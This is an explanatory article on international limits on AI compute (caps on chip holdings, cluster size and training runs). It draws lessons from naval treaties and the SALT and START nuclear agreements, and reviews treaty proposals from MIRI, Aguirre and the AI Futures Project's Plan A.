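# Layered limits on AI compute: capping chip holdings, cluster size and training runs together

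## Chips, clusters and training runs as things to limit

Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence (AI). Developers build systems such as chatbots by performing enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the most capable systems have generally taken the most calculation to build. Some researchers fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and they have proposed international agreements to limit compute, much as arms control treaties limit missiles and warheads. Several of these proposals set limits at more than one level: the chips a country may hold, the size of the clusters that join chips together, and the calculation that goes into a single AI model. As of December 2026, no international limit on compute is in force.

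### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is an integrated circuit suited to the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images. No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They therefore judge hardware mainly by its speed.

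Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Because chips differ widely in speed, treaty drafters convert them to a common unit instead of simply counting them. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the speed of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. The definition specifies the length of the numbers because many chips work faster on shorter ones. A chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two H100-equivalents. Other properties, such as the amount of fast memory, also affect how useful a chip is for AI, but Scher and colleagues consider them less important than speed.

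A cluster is a group of chips linked by a network fast enough for them to work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier AI work takes thousands of chips. The boundaries of a cluster depend on the definition used. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by sufficiently fast links, or work together on a task over a network. Under this definition, chips in two halls in different cities can form one cluster.

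### Training runs and inference

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training means adjusting those parameters by exposing the model to data, and a training run is one instance of this process. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model processes a huge and varied body of text, images or other data and acquires its general knowledge. Post-training is any training after that. It includes fine-tuning, where developers train the model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task, and reinforcement learning, where they reward good outputs to make similar ones more likely.

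Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a user's question. One inference takes very little computation compared with training. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues cite figures of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a single inference. At those figures, a trillion inferences would use as much computation as the training did. Over a widely used model's life, total inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude.

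Those figures are in FLOP, which is an amount of calculation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate. Pistillo and colleagues compare the amount to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week.

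The same arithmetic shows the scale of the compute figures in law and treaty drafts. An H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need less than twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

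### Why treaty designers reach for compute

Scher and colleagues worry about what a model can do, and say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and once it is trained, a dangerous model may already exist. A developer can estimate the total FLOP of a run before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and budget for the electricity in advance.

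Heim and Koessler also point to several practical advantages of measuring training compute. The total used in a run is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold will tend to get a weaker model, if the method is the same. And because large runs are expensive, a high threshold affects a few rich companies but not universities or small firms.

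The supply chain for advanced AI chips also depends on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate that monitored these companies could track nearly every new frontier AI chip from the factory onwards. Training data and algorithms offer no comparable point of control, because anyone who has them can copy them.

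Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of large data centres gave locations for only about 15% of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with inspectors and intelligence services could presumably do better.

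### A rough measure of capability

The case for limiting compute rests on its correlation with potential for harm. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as developers use more compute in pre-training, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with fewer errors tend to have greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is approximate. Some large models pose little danger, and a small model trained on biological data, for example, may be quite dangerous.

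The correlation between training compute and ability also changes over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold that only frontier models meet one year may cover ordinary models a few years later. Post-training weakens the correlation further. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training and similar enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning at the time usually cost around 1% as much as pre-training.

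In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues concluded that the link between pre-training compute and capability had already weakened. They pointed to models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by computing for longer during inference, and to developers' growing use of training data generated by other models. Even so, they considered training compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

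How much this looseness matters depends on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, recommend using compute as a first filter, so that a large run prompts closer examination and the results determine what precautions the developer must take. Heim and Koessler would also accept precautions based on compute alone, if regulators can lift them later should they prove unnecessary. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, and they advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability.

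A compute threshold has to be more accurate when a treaty uses it to forbid large runs than when it only selects models for evaluation. If a filter catches a harmless model, the evaluation that follows can clear it, but a prohibition has no such second stage unless the drafters add exemptions. The threshold therefore has to correspond to some actual level of danger, which Erben and colleagues think compute tracks poorly over time. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. They would set the limit low, because they think a limit set too high could be catastrophic, and would also restrict research on better algorithms. Their position is coherent, but it gives up useful models for a margin of safety that nobody can measure.

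### Compute thresholds in existing law

Existing laws use compute to select which models face extra obligations. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text as consolidated in July 2026, keeps that figure and lets the Commission change it. The company behind such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may also contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

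*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company may still train a model of any size, but crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers legal duties.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state department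 must review each year whether the definitions still cover the most advanced models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on the other two (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). All three laws centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A proposed successor to the New York law could go further and limit AI companies' computing resources (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

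President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters above a certain speed, but did not limit either. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House's AI safety pact of September 2026 is voluntary, according to the title of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

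Diplomacy has so far dealt with matters other than compute limits. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Finland, Norway and 20 other signatories want an international body to monitor AI safety. The European Union backs them, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described continuing American resistance to international rules.

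### Three limits and what they leave free

An agreement that restricts compute itself can do so in three main places.

A **run cap** limits the total FLOP used to train one model. It applies most directly to what the drafters fear, a single model of unprecedented ability. Developers may still own as many chips as they like, train any number of models just below the cap, and use as much compute as they like to run the models they have.

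A **cluster limit** restricts how much computing power may be connected at one site or in one network unless the owner declares it, accepts monitoring or obtains a licence. This limits the speed of computation but not its duration, so a cluster below the limit can run for months or years and keep adding to its total FLOP. The limit also does not restrict how many small clusters one owner may have.

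A **stock ceiling** limits the total computing power of the AI chips that a country or company holds, most naturally measured in H100-equivalents. It constrains all the holder's AI work, since training and inference use the same chips. But the holder decides how to use those chips, and could use them all for a single huge training run.

Any one of these limits, used alone, invites substitution, which means reaching a restricted result by using more of something that the rules limit loosely or not at all. When an airline charges for checked suitcases but not for cabin bags, passengers pack more into their cabin bags, and the aircraft carries much the same luggage as before. In AI, a company that has reached its cap on training runs can let its existing model compute for much longer on each hard question. It stays within the cap and may still get answers that would otherwise have required a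 larger model. Nuclear negotiators met the same difficulty decades earlier, when limits on missile launchers led states to put more warheads on each missile.

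## START's layered ceilings and the substitutions they were meant to stop

Navies had faced the same problem even earlier. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A warship counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage limit, but the treaty did not limit how many ships a navy could build below 10,000 tons.

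All five navies were soon building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed in unlimited numbers. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty closed part of the gap by limiting how many such cruisers the United States, Britain and Japan could have. Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less came under a separate tonnage limit, so Japan designed its *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on hulls that could take heavier ones. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, and a few years later its dockyards replaced the guns on each ship with ten eight-inch guns.

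### SALT and the warheads it left out

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, often called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, both intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Either side could add some submarine tubes, but only by dismantling older launchers.

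The Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the negotiators had looked for limits each side could check without entering the other's territory. Launchers suited this purpose because satellites could photograph silos. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count under a missile's nose cone.

By then, American engineers had developed the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union followed about five years later. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* reports that the two countries added some 12,000 warheads to their arsenals in the decade after SALT I. With silos frozen, adding warheads was the obvious way to expand a missile force, but the freeze does not explain all of the growth, since the United States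 was already fitting MIRVs to its missiles when it signed.

SALT I included one rule against substitution within the launcher count. Neither side could convert a silo for light or older missiles into one for modern heavy missiles, which could carry a much larger payload. SALT II, signed in 1979, placed ceilings inside one another. Of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, at most 1,320 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of those could be launchers for MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 of those could be for ICBMs. The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, but it set no ceiling on total warheads. The United States never ratified it. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, concludes that growth in warheads seriously reduced the value of both agreements.

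### How START's ceilings interlock

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It limited delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers), the warheads they carried and the weight the missiles could lift, with sublimits for the weapons that most worried the negotiators. The table compares its final ceilings for each side with those of New START, the simpler treaty that replaced it. The figures come from the treaty text (U.S. Department of State, *START Treaty*) and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

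| What each side could have | START (1991) | New START (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Heavy ICBMs within that total | 154 | No sublimit |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Limits on some types only | 800 |
| Warheads | 6,000, by agreed counting rules | 1,550 deployed |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | No sublimit |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | No sublimit |
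| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | No sublimit |
| Total throw-weight of missiles | 3,600 tonnes | No limit |

If START had limited only delivery vehicles, a country could have deployed 16,000 warheads by putting ten, the most the treaty allowed, on each of 1,600 missiles. The treaty also capped warheads at 6,000, so a country with all 1,600 delivery vehicles could average only 3.75 warheads on each, and putting ten on some missiles meant putting fewer on the rest. With only the warhead cap, a country could have put all 6,000 on 600 heavy missiles.

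The sublimits on heavy missiles closed that gap. At ten warheads each, 154 heavy missiles carry 1,540 warheads, so a country that used its full allowance reached both sublimits together. That left it 1,446 delivery vehicles and 4,460 warheads, about three warheads each. The Soviet Union was the only party with heavy ICBMs, and it had to halve its force of them. In a side letter it promised to eliminate 22 launchers a year for seven years, according to FAS's *START* (1991), a fact sheet from the week of the signing.

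These missiles worried American planners because one of them could threaten several American silos. A silo missile with many warheads is also a valuable target, which gives its owner a reason to fire it early in a crisis. Mobile ICBMs are harder to destroy, which tends to make a crisis less dangerous, but they are harder to count.

The limit of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles left at least 1,100 of the 6,000 permitted warheads for bombers. A country that preferred missiles could leave that allowance unused, but could not shift it to missiles.

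Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the payload a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. A missile with spare throw-weight could later carry more warheads, so the ceiling of 3,600 tonnes limited how many warheads a force could add as well as how many it already carried. The Soviet heavy missile, the SS-18, had a throw-weight of about 8.8 tonnes. A force of 154 used about 1,355 tonnes, or 38% of the allowance, while carrying only 31% of the permitted missile warheads.

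The reductions took place in three phases over seven years. The ceiling on delivery vehicles fell from 2,100 to 1,900 and then 1,600, and the ceiling on warheads from 9,150 to 7,950 and then 6,000. Missile warheads had their own limit in each phase, so neither side could delay cutting its missiles by retiring its bombers first.

### Counting warheads by missile type

Under START, each side calculated the other's warhead total without inspectors counting every warhead. It counted the other's launchers and bombers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads agreed for each type, a method lawyers call attribution. For most missile types, the Congressional Research Service explains, the agreed number was the most warheads that missile had carried in flight tests.

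A missile therefore counted in full even if its owner had loaded it lightly. An empty silo also counted as if it held a loaded missile, until its owner destroyed it by explosion or excavation. The United States had emptied 100 silos by 2008 without destroying them, and all still counted under START. The rule overstated actual forces, but it made hidden loading less attractive, because a country got no credit for warheads it claimed to have left off.

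For attribution to work, the agreed number had to be a real maximum. START prohibited both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than its attributed number, and from raising that number later. If a missile performed the maneuver for releasing a warhead during a test flight, that counted as a release even if no warhead came off. Missiles transmit measurements by radio during test flights, and each country had to broadcast this data unencrypted, apart from a small yearly quota, and give the other side the recordings. Inspectors could also examine selected missiles at their bases.

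A country might also test a new missile with few warheads and add more in a crisis. For most new designs, the negotiators therefore set a minimum number of warheads that each missile would count as carrying, based on its lifting power, or throw-weight. The minimum was 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle (the cone that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere) tested on that missile, rounded down. For a hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 190 kilograms, 40% of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, and 1,600 divided by 190 is about 8.4. The missile would count as at least eight warheads even if it had been tested with only three.

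Countries could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missiles by removing warheads, which negotiators called downloading. Those warheads could be put back later, which could have undermined the treaty. START therefore limited the credit for downloading to 1,250 warheads on each side and excluded heavy missiles. A country that took more than two warheads off a missile also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. For the American Minuteman III, this rule applied to any reduction. All ICBMs of one type at the same base had to carry the same attributed number, so that an extra warhead found on any one of them would be a violation.

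### A discount for bombers

The rules for bombers were much more generous. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and could carry 20 of them, while a Soviet one counted as eight and could carry 16.

START deliberately undercounted bomber weapons. According to FAS, the United States wanted to constrain heavy ICBMs and encourage both sides to rely more on slower weapons. An ICBM reaches its target in about half an hour and nobody can recall it. A bomber takes hours and its crew can turn back, so it is poorly suited to a surprise attack. Each warhead counted toward START's ceiling could be one warhead on a missile, two cruise missiles on a bomber or a bomber's whole load of bombs, so a country that wanted the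 most weapons within the limit had a reason to choose bombers.

The discount for bombers with cruise missiles applied only to the first 150 on the American side and the first 180 on the Soviet side. Each additional bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it could carry. The first 150 American bombers would have counted as 1,500 warheads but could have carried 3,000. Another 4,500 warheads on missiles would have brought the American total to the ceiling of 6,000, although the force could have carried 7,500. The negotiators accepted a less accurate total in return for a safer mix of weapons, which made sense only as long as bombers remained slow and easy to recall.

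Because some bombers counted as one warhead and others as ten, each side had to be able to tell them apart. SALT II had already led the United States to fit curved fairings to the wing roots of B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so Soviet satellites could identify them. START required visible differences between bombers of the same type that carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, other nuclear weapons or only conventional weapons. Each side exhibited its aircraft so the other's inspectors could learn these differences. The three groups had to use separate air bases, and a country could not convert a conventional bomber back to a nuclear role.

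Some weapons stayed outside START's ceilings. The treaty did not count Soviet Backfire bombers, but the Soviet Union promised separately to deploy no more than 500 of them and not to give them intercontinental range. START also did not limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. Instead, each government declared every year how many it planned to deploy, up to 880. These were political commitments, with weaker checks than the treaty provided for ICBMs.

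### New START and its expiry

START expired in December 2009, and New START entered into force in February 2011. It kept separate limits on delivery vehicles and warheads but dropped the sublimits and the throw-weight ceiling, so each country could choose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service attributes the change partly to less concern about Cold War theories of stability and partly to the American wish for flexibility. The two governments also worried less about evasion than their predecessors had.

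For missiles, New START counted the warheads actually on board instead of using an attributed number. Each side declared its total, and inspectors could visit up to ten times a year to check a missile or a few bombers. The hosts handed over a list of the warheads on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then picked a missile at random and checked it against the list. A country that hid extra warheads on many missiles would have run a high risk of discovery. Each nuclear bomber still counted as one warhead, because neither country normally kept bombs on its aircraft, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

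The limit of 800 covered launchers without missiles as well as those ready for use. It was meant to keep either side from rapidly expanding its deployed force, as FAS's *The Aftermath* explains. But because the treaty counted the warheads actually on missiles, each country got full credit for those it removed, and both kept room on their missiles to put warheads back. Doing so could take the United States from 1,550 deployed warheads to about 3,500, according to *Life after New START*.

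Russia suspended implementation of New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. No treaty now limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). No arms control negotiations were under way in December, according to its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

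President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept a limit because it has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A ceiling on AI chips would meet a similar objection from any country that has far fewer than its rivals.

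Both countries greatly reduced their forces under these treaties. Each had more than 10,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers before START, and New START's ceiling of 1,550 was more than 80% below that. It is hard to know how much of this reduction the layered ceilings achieved. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after the signing, and for most of the time START was in force, neither side was trying to expand its arsenal. The rules against substitution never had to restrain two governments in an all-out race, which is the situation advocates of compute limits have in mind.

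### Where the analogy holds for AI chips

Attribution by type carries over to chips quite well. A chip's speed depends on its design, so a treaty body can assign each chip model a number of H100-equivalents and multiply by the number of chips. An idle chip would count in full, like a lightly loaded missile. However, a developer who trains with lower-precision numbers gets more operations from the same hardware. START's 40% rule offers a precedent for handling this, since it counted what a missile could lift as well as what it had carried in tests.

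Under START, American inspectors could watch the gates of the Soviet plants that assembled mobile missiles, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah. Each mobile ICBM also had a unique identifier. AI chips come from a few factories that could be monitored in a similar way, and the chips could carry identifiers too, but there are far more of them. START allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, whereas Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier chips in the world.

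The ceiling on throw-weight resembles a cap on total chip holdings, because both limit general capacity regardless of its use. The sublimit on heavy missiles resembles a tighter limit on the largest clusters, which can complete a dangerous training run soonest. The bomber discount could correspond to more lenient counting of chips built for inference, but only if their hardware differed from that of other chips as dependably as bombers differ from missiles.

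### Where it fails

Unlike a warhead, which can be used only once, a chip can work for years. START's negotiators kept each launcher equivalent to one missile by prohibiting equipment for rapid reloading, but a chip can start a new training run as soon as the last one ends. At full speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete about 31 consecutive runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and 1,000 H100s could complete one in about four months. A cap on the number of chips therefore limits how fast a country can train models, but it doesn't limit the total amount of training unless the rules also cover time.

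Chips are also easier to regroup than warheads. A missile carries its warheads on a metal platform, which START could require a country to destroy. Engineers can split a large cluster into many separate jobs by changing its software settings, then rejoin the chips within minutes. The network sets some physical limits, since chips without fast links between them work together less efficiently. But where the cables are already in place, an inspector who finds 20 small jobs in the morning has little assurance that they will still be separate in the afternoon.

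Changing the purpose of a chip is just as easy. The same hardware can answer users' questions and then train a new model, with no alteration that a satellite could see. Converting a bomber, by contrast, involves work on the aircraft. Albon (2024), in *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, reported the price of reversing one such conversion. The sum is small for an air force, but mechanics would have to work on each aircraft, and foreign inspectors could look for the results. For a company that switches its chips from inference to training, the main cost is the business it loses while the chips are training.

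Missile testing gave START another advantage over compute limits. Military planners are reluctant to rely on a missile that has never flown with its full load, and a test flight is hard to hide. An AI developer, however, can train and test a model inside a single building. The building's electricity use may show that the chips are running and perhaps hint at the kind of work, but it does not reveal what the model can do.

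A small violation could also matter more under an AI compute agreement than under START. Hiding ten extra warheads would have added less than 0.2% to a side's permitted 6,000 and hardly changed the balance between the two countries. A single prohibited training run could produce the model that the agreement exists to prevent, and its owner could copy that model onto all its other chips. An inspection system that catches most violations may therefore be adequate for warheads but not for training runs.

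These differences shorten the warning other countries would get. To expand its missile force, a country has to take warheads out of storage, move them to its bases and mount them on missiles one at a time, but a country with a large connected cluster can begin a prohibited run almost at once. Its breakout time is therefore little more than the length of the run.

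## The proposed agreements and their numbers

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the main proposals for international limits on AI compute. They want to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that nobody could reliably control it. The strictest detailed proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than some leading models of 2025 took to train, and the loosest would allow a thousand times as much.

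Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one of the earliest of these agreements, a 2023 treaty that proposed a worldwide cap on training compute, with two thresholds. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, later promoted a plan called *A Narrow Path*. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says this plan would put all frontier AI development under a single international body, with outright prohibitions instead of graduated limits. He supports it but thinks it needs more political will than his own proposal.

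### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft treaty in November 2025. It is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while letting people keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. To get approval, the developer has to submit its code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only training methods on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities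 partway through, the technical body can order a pause.

The cap on post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and also covers any further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the parameters of many of them. A treaty could stop companies from greatly improving those models, though it could not stop people from running them.

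The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other work it considers safe. Some of these projects could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents. Anything larger has to be in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. A cluster also counts as large if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, the amount on 16 H100s. The memory test is meant to make it harder to spread a prohibited training run over many small clusters. Companies would still own their chips, although the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely. If inspectors can't reliably check the chips, the owner has to switch them off.

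Each country would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and get approval before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, much as an empty silo counted under START until its owner destroyed it.

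The register does not limit how many chips a country may hold. Chip sales between members would normally go through, so a country could keep adding chips as long as it declared each new cluster. The treaty's council may limit the total number of AI chips that factories make each year, to prevent any member from stockpiling enough for a quick breakout. But the draft gives no figure and does not require the council to act, and even a strict production limit would not settle how members divide the chips.

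A country that broke the rules, or a non-member that tried to build superintelligence, would usually face sanctions first. As a last resort, members could sabotage its AI projects or attack its data centres.

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. It has the same FLOP thresholds and cluster limit of 16, which is twice the number the book treats as clearly safe. The biggest change since then is to the council that makes decisions. The earlier draft created a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, that would decide most questions by majority vote. In the November draft, the council begins with only the United States and China, and each has a veto.

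The earlier draft also treated a training run as approved if the treaty agency did not respond within 30 days, whereas the later draft requires written permission. The later draft adds the list of approved training methods, the memory test and the power to limit chip production. Together, these changes would probably make the agreement more acceptable to the United States and China but less acceptable to all other countries.

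### Aguirre's caps on training and speed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes two caps. Training a model could take at most 10^27 FLOP, including the compute used to generate any synthetic data. An AI system could run at no more than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

MIRI's draft has no fixed equivalent to the speed cap. Aguirre compares controlling superintelligence to running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than the chief executive. A speed cap would address at least the difference in speed.

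Below the caps, the scheme relies on reporting and on controls built into the chips. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* gives an example in which companies would register every training run above 10^25 FLOP. Any high-speed cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. It would receive reports of how much computing the chips had done and could stop them by withholding permission. In *Chapter 8* (2025) of the essay's web edition, Aguirre adds that each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, so that the hardware itself would limit cluster size. Phones already have similar security features, which let owners disable stolen phones.

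The United States would start alone by asking companies to pause any run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, and would require registration and chip controls within about a year. It would then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips to create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers had very strong evidence that larger systems were safe. Until then, the caps have no listed exemptions.

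Aguirre doubts that these caps would prevent every dangerous system. He writes that a compute limit probably won't stop AI capable enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He would deal with such AI through safety regulation and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even without negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing, for example, that a model did only a narrow set of tasks, or that its compute was at most a tenth of the caps.

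Companies report their training runs and the computing they do, but the scheme does not limit how many chips they may own. They may also run many separate systems at once, each just under the speed cap.

### Plan A and limits that move

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between companies ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 the group launched an alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of how governments could avoid those outcomes. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

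*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the scenario's contributors, explains the deal. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Companies continue to develop AI there, below a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. The developers must also publish their research.

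Under Rodriguez and Cox's proposal, each country would regulate its own companies while the others check what they are doing, with no single world regulator. They estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Plan A also limits how many chips may run AI for users at each level of privacy, with lower limits where the authorities can see less of the work. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) gives the worldwide limits. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody stores their questions or the answers. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic form of this guarantee, and 100 billion could run with no such guarantee.

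These caps come closer to a ceiling on chip stocks than the other proposals do, but they restrict how chips serve users without setting a maximum for any country. The largest cap is thousands of times the world's current stock of frontier chips, so it would not constrain anyone for years.

Consumer hardware could become a gap in the limits if economic growth greatly increased its production. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A's fallback in case production heads towards about twice its current level. Governments could introduce cap-and-trade, fixing a total and letting firms trade shares of it, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Cap-and-trade would limit quantity, but only for consumer hardware.

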